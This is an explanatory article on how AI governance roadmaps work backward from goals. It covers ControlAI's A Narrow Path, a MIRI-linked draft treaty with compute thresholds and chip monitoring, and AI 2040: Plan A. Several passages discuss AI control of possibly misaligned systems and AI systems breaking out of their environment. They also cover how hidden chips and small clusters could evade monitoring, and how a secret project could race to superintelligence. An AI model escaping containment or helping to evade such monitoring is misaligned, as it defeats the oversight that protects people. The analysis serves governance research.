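# How AI governance and safety roadmaps work back from a goal to milestones

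## What is a backward-reasoned milestone?

A backward-reasoned milestone is a condition that a planner finds by starting from an outcome and asking what must already be true for it to happen. This way of planning has become common since about 2023 in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use AI systems. Campaigners who want to halt the most advanced AI use it, as do governments that want to lead in AI and researchers who want to make it safe. Their roadmaps state a goal and list what must come first, such as limits on computing power, a means of inspection, a new international body or a solution to a technical problem.

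### Forecasts, to-do lists and backward chains

A backward chain starts from a chosen outcome, the end state, and lists what must be true first for it to come about. Its items have an order because each one makes a later one possible. A to-do list contains actions that would help, such as hiring inspectors, funding safety research and opening talks with Beijing, but a government could take them in any order or do only half of them. A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen, such as "By 2030 AI systems will do most of an AI researcher's job", and whether it turns out right doesn't depend on what its author wanted.

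Planners call the method backcasting. The energy analyst John B. Robinson coined the word in 1982, crediting Amory Lovins, who had worked backwards in the 1970s from the energy system he wanted. Under Robinson's definition, which The Cynefin Co reproduces from a 1996 article by K. H. Dreborg, backcasting is about how people can obtain a desirable future, not which futures are likely. The exercise identifies the policy measures that would lead to the end point and judges its "physical feasibility", so it can conclude that no route exists. Foresight specialists still distinguish backcasting from prediction. A catalogue of methods in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) lists backcasting under "deriving actions" and Delphi, in which organisers poll experts over several rounds, under "trend identification".

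A backward chain may still need a forecast, usually to set its deadline. If a safeguard has to work before AI systems can automate AI research, the planner needs a capability arrival date, which is the date AI systems are forecast to gain a given capability. An error in that date moves every deadline in the chain, even if the steps are in the right order.

### A small example

Suppose a government wants an end state in which, on 1 January 2031, nobody in the country trains an AI model above a set size without a licence. Training is the long computation in which developers fit a model to data. Its size is usually measured by compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

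The limit needs a legal rule, a count of the chips and a way to detect breaches. Each of these is a precondition, a condition without which a later step cannot happen. Where one step has to wait for another, there is a dependency between them. Lead time is the time from starting work on a measure until it functions. With invented lead times, the chain looks like this:

| Milestone | What it has to wait for | Lead time | Latest start |
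|---|---|---|---|
| A law with a FLOP threshold is in force | Nothing in the chain | 12 months | October 2028 |
| Inspectors have located 95% of the country's AI chips | The law, which gives them the right to see sales records | 9 months | October 2029 |
| A monitor has survived six months of hostile testing | Nothing in the chain | 30 months, tests included | January 2028 |
| Monitors run at every large site in the count | The count and the tested monitor | 6 months | July 2030 |

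The last column comes from subtraction. Installation takes six months, so both the count and the tested monitor must be ready by July 2030. Going back 30 months from there puts the start of work on the monitor in January 2028, nine months before anyone needs to begin on the law. A planner who began with the present and took the obvious first step would probably have drafted the law first and met the deadline for it, and the limit would still have come into force with no means of enforcing it. (The longest chain of dependent tasks, here the 36 months that run through the monitor, is the critical path.)

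Working backwards from a goal produces conditions that are necessary but may not be sufficient. In this design, the chip count is necessary because inspectors cannot put monitors on chips they cannot locate. But a government can have a perfect register of chips without knowing what those chips are computing. Even with all four rows complete, the limit could fail, because no row provides a penalty and a company that is not punished for breaking the rule has little reason to stop. To find out whether the milestones are sufficient, the planner has to assume that all of them are met and look for ways the goal could still be missed.

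Whether a step is necessary also depends on the design. An agency that could recognise a large training run from electricity use alone would not need to count chips. When a roadmap lists a step as "required", it often shows only that the step is part of one workable route. A critic can challenge that claim by finding another route, which is a different objection from finding a gap in the chain.

### Activities and milestones

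"A monitor has survived six months of hostile testing" is a milestone because, on any given day, an outsider can find out whether it has been met. "Fund verification research" is an activity. A ministry could spend its whole research budget on verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreed rule, without obtaining a monitor that works. The milestone's wording still needs to specify who plays the attacker, what access they have to the hardware, and whether one successful evasion counts as failure. Otherwise, the monitor could meet the milestone after a few half-hearted attempts by the manufacturer's own staff, and inspectors would learn little from the test.

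AI policy has a real example of this confusion. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for evidence-based AI policy and set four milestones for researchers and policymakers, including research on the marginal risk of AI (the risk it adds to what people can already do without it) and a taxonomy of policy interventions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls the four "extremely easy to agree with" and "unworkably vague". It argues in part that existing work already meets them reasonably well. For example, the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from the literature, came out before the milestones did. It also observes that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative, which means that research on the subject has no natural end point.

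Either defect would stop a backward chain from working. If existing work already satisfies a condition, no later step has to wait for it, and if no amount of work can satisfy it, every later step waits forever. The paper's practical concern is that opponents of regulation could use such a list to delay action. The list from Bommasani and colleagues can still be a useful prompt for researchers without being a sound basis for a timetable, and their critics do call it encouraging.

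### What the AI roadmaps reason about

The end states in actual roadmaps are larger than a licensing scheme, and a few terms recur in them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some authors want to prevent it altogether, and others want to delay it until it is safe. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and many authors consider it a precondition for everything else.

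Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It matters to planners because it could shorten the time they have for all their other steps. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors.

Many chains pass through compute because it is the most tangible thing that AI developers need. Code and trained models are very easy to copy, but advanced chips come from a handful of firms. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. Developers then install tens of thousands of chips in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts, so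 the largest sites are hard to hide. A government can count this hardware, license it or refuse to export it.

How far this applies depends on the kind of AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concluded that an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that others can monitor and control. For AI that is risky but accessible, Vermeer looked instead to the governance of genetic engineering. A chain of milestones that depends on compute therefore assumes that dangerous systems will keep needing many chips.

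### Backcasting by name: the 2024 workshop

The British government's *The Futures Toolkit* sets out a procedure for backcasting. Facilitators describe a preferred future, then work back towards the present with participants, asking what had to happen before each event to enable it. Participants pick out the critical events and score each as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. For events outside their control, they identify who does control them and how they might influence the outcome. This scoring would be useful in AI policy, where a plan may depend on the consent of a foreign government or a company's board.

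AI policy work has rarely used the method by name. An exception is a one-day workshop that RAND, an American research organisation, ran with the Long Run Institute in Washington on 12 June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. The 12 participants included senior business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff, policy experts and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with one of the hosts.

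The organisers supplied two end states, both visions of human flourishing in 2045. In "Rising Choir", robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks, the world economy has grown twentyfold, and an open-source AI tool gathers public opinion so that billions of people can take part directly in decisions. In "The Singularis", people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people who have none. Two groups each took one end state and imagined they had written a best-selling book in 2045 on how, against the expectations of 2025, AI had brought this world about. The book was to cover the key actions between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or hindered. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed each group's spokesperson as if they were the book's author.

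In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario, doubting for instance that new technology would bring the promised productivity. The Singularis group sketched a route in which patients demand AI implants for chronic disease, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: the displacement of workers by industrial technology, the booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then reworked their pathways. The Rising Choir group talked about rebuilding twentieth-century institutions, and the Singularis group talked about regulators who lack their own expertise and depend on the companies for technical advice.

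Lempert and colleagues concluded that history appeared to widen the participants' imagination and make their discussion more realistic, but they note that they did not formally evaluate this. For future workshops, they suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing them with groups that see no historical cases. Without that comparison, the afternoon's discussion may have been broader simply because participants were on their second attempt at the problem and had already raised their first objections. The organisers would also let participants write their own scenarios, add more data to the scenarios, and invite a wider range of people.

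The day produced little that could serve as a milestone. The proceedings record policy themes, including a fresh approach to antitrust, more expertise inside government and multilateral cooperation, but no dated sequence of conditions that someone could later mark as met or missed. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy had already identified this as a general weakness of backcasting in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*. They found that the method is good at describing distinct futures but often has only a weak link to present policy. A guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) adds that optimism bias can persist even when people work backwards. Starting from success may well encourage that bias, since participants have already agreed that the plan worked.

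### Recognising it without the name

Most AI roadmaps that reason backward do not use the word backcasting, and *AI 2040: Plan A*, which runs from the present to 2040, is one of many that a reader has to recognise by their structure. The title "roadmap" settles nothing, since the roadmapping exercise in *The Futures Toolkit* begins from today and moves forward. Three signs are more reliable:

1. The author fixes the outcome before the steps, and defends it as desirable (or as the only tolerable one) rather than as likely.
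2. The author justifies each step by a later one, in phrases such as "before this can happen" or "this requires". If a reader strikes out a step, something further on loses its support.
3. The author sets dates by counting back from the end state, or from a capability arrival date, and does not simply add up how long current work will take.

A workshop from July 2026 shows why it helps to check all of them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how the non-profit and the Windfall Trust brought together 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to "work backward" from 2030 to actions for 2026. Participants considered two futures, one in which AI disrupts work gradually and one in which jobs disappear faster than new ones arise. The organisers had not chosen either future as a goal, and participants looked for measures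 that would work in both. The proposals that drew more support, such as wider collective bargaining and more generous unemployment insurance, do not depend on one another, so the result is closer to a to-do list tested against two possible futures.

Some groups proposed triggers, which start a measure agreed in advance when a certain condition is observed, rather than on a calendar date. These triggers would have expanded unemployment insurance automatically. Other participants objected that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis forced them to.

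## What steps do the proposals to halt superintelligence derive?

Two documents work back in detail from the goal of a halt. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) followed a year later with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California. Both groups want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to control it, but they arrive at different first steps.

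### A Narrow Path, read from its last phase

The plan has three phases. In the last, Flourishing, people build AI that transforms the economy and stays under human control. This requires a science that does not exist yet: a theory of intelligence, reliable ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. Developing that science takes years, so the middle phase, Stability, sets up international institutions to keep the controls on AI from collapsing in the meantime when states compete or someone develops AI in secret. Those controls must be in place first, so the opening phase, Safety (numbered Phase 0), establishes laws and regulators that stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.

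The summary of *A Narrow Path* treats the 20 years as a design requirement, not an estimate of how long the science will take. It asks what response would solve the problem for at least that long, and claims that Phase 0 would do so if governments carry it out correctly. The measures must therefore be strong enough to last, and a rule that developers could evade after five years of cheaper training would fail the test. Scher and colleagues don't set a fixed number and describe a halt of potentially decades. They think a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that can last a long time because leaders could still decide later that a shorter halt was enough.

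Phase 0 rests on four conditions, which the blogger starship006 (2024) lists in a critique of the plan:

- No AI system improves other AI systems. This closes the route through automated AI R&D.
- No AI system is capable of breaking out of its environment, where its operators could no longer switch it off.
- No AI system is "unbounded", which roughly means that developers must be able to predict and limit what it can do.
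- No AI system reaches superhuman level at general tasks.

National regulators would enforce these conditions. Developers would need a licence for models above a certain size. Before deployment, they would also need a valid safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are and be able to shut a system down. The regulators could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

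The ban on AI improving AI is the most contested of the four. One reader of *A Narrow Path* objected that the ban would be too unpopular to enact, or that a milder version would be too weak to be useful. A co-author replied that it covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write themselves. A reader then pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems run on weights that developers find by optimisation. The ban would therefore still apply to a language model that helps to write training code. It would probably require developers to give up more now than in 2024, given Anthropic's June 2026 data on models that help to build their successors.

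ControlAI has since adapted the licensing scheme for individual governments. In a general brief, it proposes turning national AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, into independent regulators that license developers. Its British version would give that role to the UK's institute, under the science and technology ministry. For the United States, it adds a licence for each application, so that a company cannot build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for one harmless use. The American regulator could also enforce the prohibitions against models below the size thresholds, which is relevant to the objection that dangerous research can be done at a small scale.

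### The MIRI agreement and its thresholds

Scher and colleagues aim to stop AI development before it produces systems that can automate AI research. Nobody knows how large a training run would produce such a system, so they set the size limits low and call their numbers best guesses. Earlier in 2025, MIRI researchers had compared a halt of this kind with three other strategic scenarios.

| Limit | Level | Rule |
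|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | States ban any larger training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | States ban any larger run that trains an existing model further |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Developers report larger runs in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve them in writing |
| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025 | Owners may keep such clusters only in monitored facilities |

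The H100 is an Nvidia chip used here as the unit of computing capacity. By 2025, some developers had already trained models with more compute than the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. As a precedent, the draft's commentary cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

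Each remaining measure exists because the ban on large training runs would fail without it. As in the licensing example, inspectors need to know how many chips exist and what they are computing. With current technology, inspectors need physical access to the chips to check what they are computing. They cannot visit thousands of buildings, so the parties must find the existing chips and move them to declared facilities.

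Scher and colleagues reject a register of only newly made chips as insufficient, though it would be much easier to set up, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the world's stock. They also reject voluntary registration, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each country 120 days after the treaty enters into force to locate, list and consolidate its clusters.

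The limit of 16 chips makes cheating slow. At an H100's rated speed, 16 of them would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, and about four years at half that speed, a common assumption for real training. A cheater who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which is easier to find. The FLOP threshold and the cluster limit therefore depend on each other.

### Why the thresholds have to fall

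A FLOP threshold measures the effort that goes into a training run. What governments care about is the capability that comes out, and the effort needed for a given capability keeps shrinking as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that the agreement takes effect, the limits stay where they are, and research continues at that pace:

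| Years after the start | Compute for what first took 10^24 FLOP | Time on 16 hidden H100s at half speed | Cluster limit that would restore the original four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | Under 2 chips |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks | 0.6 of a chip |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days | 0.2 of a chip |

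By the third year, inspectors would have to monitor every H100 to keep the protection they started with. Early in the fifth year, a developer could reach the capability that the treaty was meant to forbid with a training run below 10^22 FLOP, which is too small to require reporting. Lowering the thresholds each year would postpone this, but eventually governments would be policing consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

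The agreement would therefore restrict the research itself, prohibiting work on better general-purpose algorithms and work that would help people defeat the monitoring. This is partly because algorithms improve steadily and partly because a single invention could bring a large jump with little warning. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress.

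The research ban depends in turn on the training inspections. Runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm in the training code is evidence of forbidden research. Because the ban keeps the thresholds meaningful and the inspections help enforce the ban, the two measures belong in the same step of a backward chain. That step would be hard to take in the United States, where courts presume that a government order against publication is unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

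The steps also need to begin before developers train a system that can automate much of AI research. After that, a ban on further training is no longer enough, because running the system can itself speed up the search for better algorithms. Governments would then have to control the everyday use of AI as well as training, by more invasive means. In the forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite, the median date for such automation falls between 2028 and 2033. They considered their draft technically sufficient if governments adopted it when it was written, in late 2025, but warned that progress could make it less effective.

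### National law or an international agreement first?

*A Narrow Path* puts national action first. Countries are to implement Phase 0 immediately, and most of the international institutions come in Phase 1, although Phase 0 also relies on a treaty. ControlAI's earlier work was more international from the start. Two of the three proposals in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) were a multinational consortium to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight and a global cap on training compute.

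Scher and colleagues begin with an agreement led by the United States and China that would require member countries to adopt national bans. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

These estimates, even if they are only roughly right, pose a serious problem for Phase 0. It is meant to keep everyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, but one country's law cannot do that when a foreign competitor is six months behind. Every country with a capable developer would have to pass similar laws at about the same time, which governments would be very unlikely to do without some agreement among themselves. National law can still be a useful start, since it creates the regulator and licensing records that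 a treaty would need.

The first step in the MIRI chain, by contrast, depends on two governments that do not yet want to take it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt. They predict that leaders will become willing once they understand the risk, but the parties to a treaty cannot arrange this. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures.

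This is a change from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, which did not recommend smaller steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand and might not become clearer in time. The later version is more politically realistic, but its approach takes time, which by its own account may be short.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* describes how to start without waiting for a treaty. In its example, the US executive asks companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. It also opens talks with other countries that host AI development and tells them it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps. The weakness is that the pause could end because other countries refused, even if AI had become no safer.

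### When would the halt end?

A halt "until it is safe" needs a definition of safe, and neither document has one that an outsider could check. The summary of *A Narrow Path* describes what Phase 2 should build, including the science of intelligence and the methods of measurement, but names no result that would show the work was good enough. The 20 years are a minimum, and reaching the end of them would not show that anyone had learned to control a superintelligence.

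Scher and colleagues go somewhat further. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a single development project under global monitoring that proceeds with caution.

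Leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical stability. The proposal leaves the details open to debate, and its requirements are still too vague to serve as milestones. "Years-long" could mean three years or thirty, and a requirement for consensus needs to specify whose agreement counts and how many of those people may dissent.

Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, when people could no longer recover from a mistake. Researchers would work mostly with weaker systems during the halt, so their track record would be evidence about the easier problems, and the halt would prevent them from collecting direct evidence about the harder ones. The agreement does allow supervised exceptions for training above the Strict Threshold, including for safety evaluations. These could provide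 a little of the missing evidence, but each increase in scale would bring back some of the danger that the halt is meant to avoid. A workable exit condition would have to set out which results on weaker systems justify the next increase in scale, and why.

The MIRI text is clearer about who decides. An Executive Council must approve lasting changes to the thresholds. At first its only members are the United States and China, and each has a veto, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. The head of the agreement's technical body may change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

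The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shared this power among a council of 15 countries, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could change the thresholds over American and Chinese objections. An application to train below the ban threshold counted as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, whereas the November text requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The revision makes the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, but gives every other country less say over when AI development resumes.

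In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a pause begins when AI safety institutes determine that the risks, including loss of control, have become unacceptable. The same institutes could in principle also judge when to end a pause, though they would face the same shortage of evidence about systems that nobody has built.

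An agreement might also end without meeting any condition. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders who suspect a secret project might weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### What the halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that its inspections could leak sensitive information and that it would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as intolerable. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower, or who expects superintelligence to be a long way off, has much less reason to accept them.

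On lost benefits, they reply that people would keep today's models and that the agreement allows specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical technology. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) make a similar case for "tool" or "narrow" AI, which the group expects to remain powerful enough for uses from cancer research to national security. How many of AI's benefits these exceptions preserve depends on whether the useful abilities can be separated from the dangerous ones. If the best medical research assistant turns out to be a very capable general model, the exception will not cover it, and patients will lose some of the benefits.

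One worry is that a state could abuse its powers to track chips, review training runs and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the current course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. But they do not think developers are on track to align a superintelligence, and nobody would control an unaligned one, so this argument is most persuasive to people who are more optimistic about alignment than Scher and colleagues are.

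The hardest objection concerns small-scale research. A reader of *A Narrow Path* said its main weakness is that governments cannot easily block better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. The MIRI numbers support this objection. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at half speed could complete about 25 experiments a year, each just under the 10^22 FLOP at which reporting begins, and only the ban on research would prevent them.

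Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. They consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that the agreement would fail if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute. The small number of skilled people is also less reassuring if AI systems can do the research, because a small group with a capable model could then do work that once took a large team, leaving fewer people to interview or to blow the whistle.

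## How does AI 2040: Plan A get from today to 2040?

Scher and colleagues leave the length of their halt open, but *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario motivated by a similar worry, dates almost every step. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project. The non-profit is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race between AI companies ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

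Although *AI 2040: Plan A* is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction, it recommends only that governments make the deal, and it predicts what would follow if they did. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal commentary by a writer who contributed to the text, explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to thwart America when doing so would benefit them. The scenario can therefore be used to explore whether wise American policy would be enough, but not how likely America is to adopt it.

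### Working back from 2040

The dates below follow the outline in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, and most of the detail comes from *Introducing Plan A*.

| Date | Step | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Governments relax the limits and give trusted AIs control of critical systems | Researchers can make AIs trustworthy and prove it to both governments |
| 2035–39 | Capability stays at the level of top human experts while AIs work on alignment | Guards can contain AIs that nobody fully trusts yet |
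| 2030–35 | Both countries raise a shared capability ceiling in step | They can measure capability and see into each other's data centres |
| From 2029 | Inspectors trace existing chips and move them to monitored sites | Chipmakers cooperate, their sales records are good, and the monitoring equipment works |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree and pause the development of new models | Both leaders would rather share the lead than race for it |

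In the last step, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes nuclear weapons. Human leaders keep control of everyday policy, but an AI would refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. The reasoning is that the main dangers left by then, such as cheating on the deal or a nuclear war, would come from people.

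The 2040 date matters more for this handover than for superintelligence. By about 2040, there must be an AI that is roughly as capable as the best humans and that people can trust with a nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, AI systems start improving themselves rapidly soon afterwards, but according to the commentary, that timing was chosen for narrative flow. If the trusted AIs needed until 2100 to be sure that a superintelligence would be safe, people should give them that time.

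The AIs themselves do most of the work of creating that trust. During the pause, companies run millions to billions of systems as able as the best human researchers, and tens of billions of researcher-years go into alignment. The pause begins at this level because much weaker AIs could not do the research, and nobody could safely contain much stronger ones. The plan relies on AI control, which means guarding and watching AI systems closely enough that they cannot do serious harm even if they are misaligned. Researchers must also get honest work from these systems before knowing how to make them honest. The commentary describes an early stage of research aimed at this problem, in which people use whatever useful work they can get from the AIs to make them trustworthy enough for the next stage.

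The pause also addresses a difficulty in the MIRI agreement, under which researchers would spend the halt studying systems too weak to show the hardest alignment problems. Plan A lets them study stronger systems, but it requires building those systems first.

*Introducing Plan A* allows about ten years for this research, but the scenario has only about five between the start of the pause and the handover. If the research takes ten years, the handover slips to the mid-2040s, and the rest of the plan becomes less safe as time passes.

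Before the pause, existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train and sell models, but only in monitored data centres and only up to a shared ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. Equal AI would not guarantee equal power, because the two economies could still grow at different rates. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore also limits AI-driven growth, which may take place only in special economic zones that all parties monitor.

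Neither government would accept the ceiling if it could not see what the other was training, so the plan first requires them to track and control AI chips. The two governments order the few companies that design and make the chips to supply only licensed customers, and they send auditors into the factories. Finding the chips already in use is harder. Inspectors trace those outside the largest data centres through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, which *Plan A* estimates would find 98.5 per cent. The chips then go to licensed sites, or "whitesites", where auditors from the other country can check how they are being used. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring equipment is one to two years from being ready. For the sites to open in 2030, engineers would need to start serious work on it in 2028 or 2029, possibly before any agreement had been signed.

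In the scenario, the deal comes in 2029, about a year before AI systems would have fully automated AI R&D, and AI 2040: Plan A describes its plan as succeeding "only in the nick of time". It also says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. Counted from 2026, that range begins two years before the deal. If the early part of the range is taken seriously, 2029 is best read as a date chosen to make the story concrete. AI 2040: Plan A treats the date in much the same way, since it calls for governments to adopt something like the plan soon.

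### Four principles

Four principles run through all these steps: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely and keep the process reversible.

Buying time means using the 2030s to solve alignment at a pace the two governments choose. That pace would not feel slow to the people living through it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and a mid-2030s America in which only 8 per cent of people have paid work. A "citizen's dividend" replaces wages. In *Introducing Plan A*, it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

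Research transparency requires companies to publish all their AI research. Other governments can then see what companies are doing and enforce the rules, and companies have less reason to race for better algorithms that their rivals will read about. Kokotajlo also wants the public to have access to advanced models that companies now keep for internal testing. He told the Washington Post that he expects the companies to dislike this, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*.

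Plan A spreads AI widely because a tiny group, or even one person, could otherwise control the world's only superintelligences. Under the plan, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries outside the two main powers host some of the computing capacity and robot production. This is unusual for a proposal to slow AI. The MIRI draft, for example, tries to prevent anyone from having advanced AI, while Plan A gives many users supervised access to systems that match the most capable humans.

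Reversibility means that governments can still turn back. The plan preserves it mainly through mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side keeps the means to destroy the AI hardware in the other's data centres if the deal breaks down. Neither side can then expect to gain by breaking the deal.

Transparency conflicts with reversibility, because a published algorithm cannot be unpublished and the people running a hidden cluster can read it too. AI 2040: Plan A tries to limit the damage by getting most of the progress from additional compute, which a hidden project would lack, and less from new algorithms. How well this works depends on whether companies find a powerful algorithm anyway.

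### Why there is a latest date

*A short summary of AI 2040* gives two main reasons for rejecting Plan S, a nearly complete pause with no fixed end, which could allow more time to make alignment safer. First, the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps leaving the world in a worse geopolitical position when the race resumed. Second, the longer the pause lasted, the greater the chance that someone would secretly build superintelligence.

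*Introducing Plan A* argues that the parties to an AI deal should aim to get what they want from it within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend not to last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023 and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

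The second reason is the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors miss. There would be about 66 declared chips for every hidden one, so a secret project would move slowly. AI 2040: Plan A calculates that it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems improve themselves so fast that their owner might gain a decisive advantage. A project that began in 2029 would reach that point in the early 2040s at the earliest. A handover in 2040 would come just before then, but waiting until the mid-2040s might let the secret project get there first.

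Better algorithms also bring the danger closer, as they do under the MIRI agreement. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a training run that needed 100,000 chips in 2030 would need fewer than two in 2040. The rate might well be lower under Plan A, and the commentary mentions easy ways to slow it down. The MIRI draft bans research into better algorithms, but Plan A favors finishing sooner, because stopping the improvement could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

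Unlike the main text, the commentary notes that a delay also postpones whatever AI could do about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. The writer thinks this reason allows a somewhat longer wait than the others do, though still decades rather than centuries.

### The authors' odds

The plan's authors do not expect it to happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors put its chance at between 3 and 15 per cent. That range may already be out of date, because Kokotajlo has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview in which he explains why.

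Friedman also reports that the authors' own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, a short calculation shows how large it is. Let *q* be the yearly risk. The chance of getting through ten years is then (1 − *q*)^10, which must equal 0.52:

*q* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063

That is about 6.3 per cent a year. A deal signed in 2029 would have a 68 per cent chance of still being intact in 2035 and a 49 per cent chance in 2040. Its chance of lasting fifty years would be about 4 per cent, which supports setting a latest date. If alignment research continued until 2045 instead of 2040, the chance of the deal still being intact at the end would fall from 49 to 35 per cent.

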